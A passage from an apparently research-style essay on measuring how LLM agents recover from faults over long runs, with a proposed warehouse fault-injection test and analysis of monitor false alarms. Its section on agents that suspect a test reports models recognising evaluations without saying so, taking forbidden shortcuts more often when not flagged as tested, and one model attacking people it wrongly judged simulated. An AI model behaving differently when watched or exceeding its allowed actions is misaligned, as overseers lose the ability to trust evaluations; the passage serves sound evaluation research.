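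Part of the improvement probably came from clearer instructions. The standard prompt told agents to complete every part of the task and did not mention stopping, even though stopping is the only correct response to a permanent fault in a single chain. When the fault was obvious, Gemini's success in those tasks rose from 9% to 60% with the warning, so the 9% figure is weak evidence about whether it could recognise a broken tool.

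The warning also shows that an agent's recovery can change a great deal while its weights stay the same. If a warning at the start of the prompt lost influence as the prompt grew, the agent would check its tools less carefully and recover less often. Zhu and colleagues' runs were too short to show whether this happens.

### People and agents sharing an orchard

Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, compared groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents in a game about a shared orchard. Six trees hold up to 64 apples. Apples grow back depending on how many are left on the tree, and a tree disappears for good if somebody picks its last apple. One computer-controlled player always harvests too much. The researchers added one to three shocks per game. Each shock removed each apple with a probability of 30%, 50% or 70%, but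 spared trees with only one apple. Both kinds of group played with and without communication.

The resilience score compares a disturbed game with an undisturbed baseline:

score = (time before the shock + F × time spent falling + R × time spent recovering) / total time

F and R are the average levels during the fall and the recovery, as fractions of the baseline. Suppose a shock comes at step 50 of a 250-step game, and the number of apples then averages 70% of the baseline for 20 steps and 90% for the remaining 180. The score is (50 + 14 + 162) / 250 ≈ 0.90. The printed formula uses totals instead of averages for F and R, which would give an undisturbed group a score far above the intended 1. Judging by the reported scores, though, the researchers appear to have used averages. They computed the score for apples, surviving trees, equality and how regularly the players ate, then combined the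 four.

People scored higher than the GPT-4 groups, and their scores stayed high as the shocks became more severe. The GPT-4 groups' scores fell sharply without communication. Communication helped them, but they still did badly under the most severe shocks.

This difference only partly reflects recovery, because Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues used one baseline for all the groups. A group that overharvests even without shocks will score badly however well it recovers from them. GPT-4 is also a very old model now.

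The researchers then made the game four times as long and slowed the apples' regrowth. Only people played this version, because the GPT-4 groups had used up the apples before step 250 of the shorter game. Human groups that could communicate scored above 0.79 in all nine combinations of number and severity of shocks.

### Early and late in the same run

Moving the faults to different points in a run would not be enough to fix this, because both scores depend on when a fault occurs. Suppose an agent wastes four calls after a fault. If it needed a minimum of ten more calls to finish, its recovery cost is 1 − 10/14 ≈ 0.29. If the fault came later, when it needed only two, the cost is 1 − 2/6 ≈ 0.67, so the agent seems worse at recovering. The orchard score instead improves when the fault comes later. If the shock in the earlier example came at step 200 instead of 50, with the same fall and partial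 recovery, the score would rise from 0.90 to 0.96.

The closest data on early and late recovery come from agents' own errors. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia et al., 2026) examined 1,403 such errors on websites and in desktop software. Agents corrected 725 of them, often within a few steps. The study also compared 613 pairs of errors, each from a single run in which the agent corrected the first error before making the second. It found that correcting an error could help an agent recover from later errors of the same type, so recovery may sometimes improve with practice during a run. But the errors in a pair could differ in difficulty, and every pair began with a successful correction, which excludes runs in which the agent had already stopped recovering.

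Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, used a better-controlled method. They showed an agent outdated information a quarter of the way through a household task, then continued the run from the same point with and without a recovery step, in which the agent looked at its surroundings again. This step helped some runs succeed but made others fail that would have succeeded without it. They varied how soon the recovery step came but always introduced the fault at the same relative point in the run. The portfolio takeovers likewise gave each run a single shock.

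### A proposed test

Nobody seems to have published the following test, and its numbers are invented. An agent manages a simulated warehouse for 400 steps, filling orders that are equally hard throughout. It does 20 runs in each of ten different warehouses, or 200 in all. The experimenter saves the complete state of every run, including the prompt, the agent's notes and the stock, at steps 50, 200 and 350.

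From each saved state, the experimenter starts 40 copies of the agent and lets them run for 20 steps. In half of them, the storage tool once reports 40 boxes of a product when there are only 4. The other half receive the true number. At each step, a program scores from 0 to 1 how well the agent's action fits its goal and the real stock. The gap caused by the fault is the average score of the copies given the true number minus the average score of those given the false one. Any decline that affects both groups equally cancels out.

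The recovery factor is the share of this gap that remains after each step. The experimenter estimates it by fitting a curve to the gaps, and might get these results:

| Age of the run | Gap at first | One step later | Two steps later | Three steps later | Recovery factor | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.0 steps |
| Step 200 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 1.9 steps |
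| Step 350 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 4.3 steps |

In this example, the fault does the same damage at every age, but its effects last about four times as long at step 350 as at step 50. To find out why, the experimenter could give a fresh agent the stock and notes from step 350 without the old prompt. The long prompt would be the likely cause if this agent's recovery factor were 0.50, but if it were 0.85, the cause would be the notes or the state of the warehouse.

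Slower recovery would be a warning only if it predicted which runs fail. The 200 original runs never receive the fault, so the experimenter can let them continue to the end and check whether those whose copies recovered slowly were more likely to fail later than other runs of the same warehouse. All runs saved at step 200 have the same step count, so step count alone has an AUROC of 0.5 among them. A fair test would train one predictor on step count and current error rate and another on those two plus the recovery factor, then compare them on new runs. If the recovery factor raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.74, it would be adding information. If the AUROC stayed at 0.66, recovery might be slowing equally in all runs, which would not help predict which ones fail.

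The warning also has to come before the run becomes unrecoverable, which may happen long before anything looks wrong. *PIVOT* (2026) tested this by resuming failed travel-planning runs from saved steps to see whether they could still succeed. Of the 20 runs for which it could identify the point of no return, 14 reached it partway through and only two at the last step. But in all 27 failed runs where an automatic check found a conflict, the wrong value first appeared in the final plan.

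### What could weaken slowly

The design of the proposed test meets several of the conditions for critical slowing down. The simulator provides the true state, the faults are identical, the copies supply many measurements, and the comparison includes successful runs. It's less clear whether agents meet the conditions about gradual change and tipping points.

If an agent's weights are fixed, prompt length is plausibly something that changes slowly. A step that adds 500 tokens to a prompt of 100,000 makes it only 0.5% longer, so the length would hardly change during a recovery of a few steps. The number of uncorrected errors and of things to track could also grow gradually.

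However, many failures may begin abruptly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the first error in 71 of the failed runs it examined was in the agent's knowledge of its task, such as a plan or a belief about what a web page showed. One false entry in a plan can cause a failure without any gradual decline beforehand, so earlier recovery tests might show nothing unusual.

The evidence that agents have a tipping point is also thin. *Feedback-Coupled Memory Systems* (2026) presents a mathematical model of coordination in which recovery time grows without limit near a threshold. The model shows how a tipping point could arise, but not that working agents have one. *Human Values Matter* (2026) measured lag-1 autocorrelation in simulated communities of language-model agents and found 0.985 in one condition and 0.958 in another, where the agents lacked a particular value. This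 small difference in autocorrelation corresponds to a large difference in half-life, about 46 time steps versus 16. But the paper compared communities with each other, so it doesn't show that any one community recovered more slowly as it approached collapse.

Even if recovery really does slow, failure may not be near. *Memory reshapes stability landscapes* (2026) found that memory alone can slow a system's recovery and raise its autocorrelation far from any tipping point. An agent's prompt is a kind of memory, so older copies might recover more slowly just because they have more history. *Beyond Critical Slowing Down* (2026) argues that how fast a system recovers and how close it is to escaping its current stable state are separate questions. The proposed test could address both by also varying the size of the fault, for example by falsifying one, three or ten stock counts, to find the largest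 fault from which each copy recovers.

### What summarising does to the measurements

A harness that summarises or clears old context can change the prompt more in one step than the previous hundred steps did. If this happens during a recovery test, the summary may leave out the false stock count, and the agent will seem to recover at once. Or the summary may include the false count as a fact and leave out the evidence against it, so that the agent never recovers. Neither result is much evidence of how well the agent was correcting itself before the summary.

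Summaries can also create false signs of slowing in an ordinary series. Suppose an agent's score has a variance of 1 and no autocorrelation, and a summary shifts its average by 2 points. In a window centered on the summary, the shift adds 1 to the variance and nearly 1 to the covariance of successive scores. This raises the lag-1 autocorrelation from 0 to about 0.5, even though every fluctuation still disappears within one step.

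An evaluator should therefore end each measurement window at a summary and record the number of steps since the previous summary and since the start of the run. Copying the agent just before and just after a summary would also be useful. If the later copies recovered much faster, summarising would have restored some resilience, and the harness could use it as a remedy.

### The cost of making copies

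The proposed test needs 200 × 3 × 40 = 24,000 copies, which run for 480,000 steps in total, six times the 80,000 steps of the original runs. Even then, if scores vary between copies with a standard deviation of 0.2, a gap measured with 20 faulty and 20 clean copies has a standard error of about 0.06. That is small enough to detect the initial gap of 0.40, but not the 0.05 that remains after three steps in the young copies. If 40 of the 200 original runs failed, each AUROC would also have a standard error of about 0.05, so a first study could detect only a fairly large improvement in prediction.

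Using fewer copies could miss the most important cases. In *AgentPerturb* (2026), disturbances raised one model's average token use in successful runs by 73% but barely changed the median, because a few recoveries used a very large number of tokens. An experimenter could instead save money by starting with two ages and one warehouse, and by stopping copies once they have clearly recovered.

The test also requires an environment that the experimenter can save and restart, which most deployed agents don't have, so it's better suited to evaluating an agent before release. If slow recovery did predict failure in those evaluations, developers could look for an easier way to measure recovery from ordinary logs, such as the time an agent takes to correct its own errors.

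Monitoring ordinary behaviour would take even less work. Rath's *Agent Drift* proposes an index that combines 12 measures, including consistency of answers, use of tools and agreement between agents, and flags drift when it falls below 0.75 in three consecutive windows. But Rath simulated all 847 workflows, including the agents' behaviour and the labels for correct answers. The reported 42% fall in task success is therefore a projection, not evidence that the index works on real agents. The index also includes how often people have to intervene, so its link with human interventions is partly circular.

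### Faults that stay in the prompt

If an experimenter injected the same fault repeatedly in one run, each fault would leave a false reading, and perhaps a correction, in the agent's prompt. The agent might then recover more slowly from later faults, or faster because it had learned to distrust the tool. Injecting each fault into a separate copy of the run avoids this problem and leaves the original run free of faults.

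A faulty copy of the agent still has the false reading in its prompt after correcting it. To measure the reading's lasting effect, the experimenter could delete it from some faulty copies after the correction and compare their later behaviour with that of the faulty copies that keep it.

The effect of a fault may also appear late. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) compared disturbed and undisturbed runs and found that a fault could stay hidden for several turns, until the agent reused the affected information. In the warehouse, a false stock count might have no effect until somebody orders the product. The experimenter should therefore schedule an order for that product right after the fault at every age, because otherwise a delay in using the count could look like a delay in recovering.

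### Agents that suspect a test

Current models often consider whether they are being tested. In pre-release testing by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of episodes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). An agent that suspects a test might check its tools more carefully than usual, and an absurd fault, such as a negative price, could reveal the test.

Removing runs in which the agent mentions a test would not solve this. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

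The effect of suspicion on the results is also hard to predict. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling the models that they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them what the test measured changed their scores substantially, for the better if the description was correct and for the worse if it was wrong. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small, tentative experiment that added a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while Fable 5.1 hardly changed.

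Comparing early and late copies of the same agent removes part of this problem, because a constant level of suspicion would affect both. But suspicion could still grow during a run as clues accumulate. An evaluator could use faults taken from real tool logs and repeat the test with and without telling the agent the test's purpose. If telling the agent changed recovery by the same amount no matter how long it had been running, the comparison between early and late copies would be more trustworthy.

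Bad results should count even if the agent suspected a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend treating undesired behaviour as important evidence of alignment failures even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing the people it was attacking were simulated. The same reasoning applies to an agent that fails to recover because it wrongly dismisses a fault as part of a test.

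### False alarms

Suppose slow recovery does predict failure, and a monitor based on it catches 80% of the runs that will fail while flagging 10% of the sound ones. If 5% of runs fail, then out of 1,000 runs:

- 50 fail, and the monitor catches 40 of them.
- 950 are sound, and the monitor flags 95 of them.

The monitor raises 135 alarms, and 40 of them (about 30%) are right. If only 1% of runs failed, about 7% of the same monitor's alarms would be right. More reliable agents therefore need a monitor with fewer false alarms.

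The monitor in this example is much better than most of the early signals measured in agents so far. If scores in sound and failing runs followed bell curves of equal width, its AUROC would be about 0.93. Early stress reached an AUROC of 0.616 in the retail task. With the same curves, a monitor at that level that flagged 10% of sound runs would catch only about 19% of failures, and about 9% of its alarms would be correct.

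Repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm during a run. If a monitor tests an agent 20 times during a run, with an independent 10% chance of a false alarm each time, it will flag 88% of sound runs at least once. To keep that share at 10%, the chance of a false alarm per check has to be about 0.5%.

Recent studies of natural systems also give reason for caution. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) found no usable warning of honey bee colony collapse. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) compared recovery times before roads iced over with recovery times when no ice formed, and did not find consistent slowing before icing.

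In the example with 135 alarms, a harness that cancels every flagged run stops 40 bad runs but also loses 95 sound ones. If it only pauses the agent and has it check its notes against the real stock, the 95 false alarms may do little harm. But such checks can also make a sound run go wrong, as the recovery step did in Xiao and colleagues' experiment, so the evaluator has to count the runs that the response spoils as well as those it saves.
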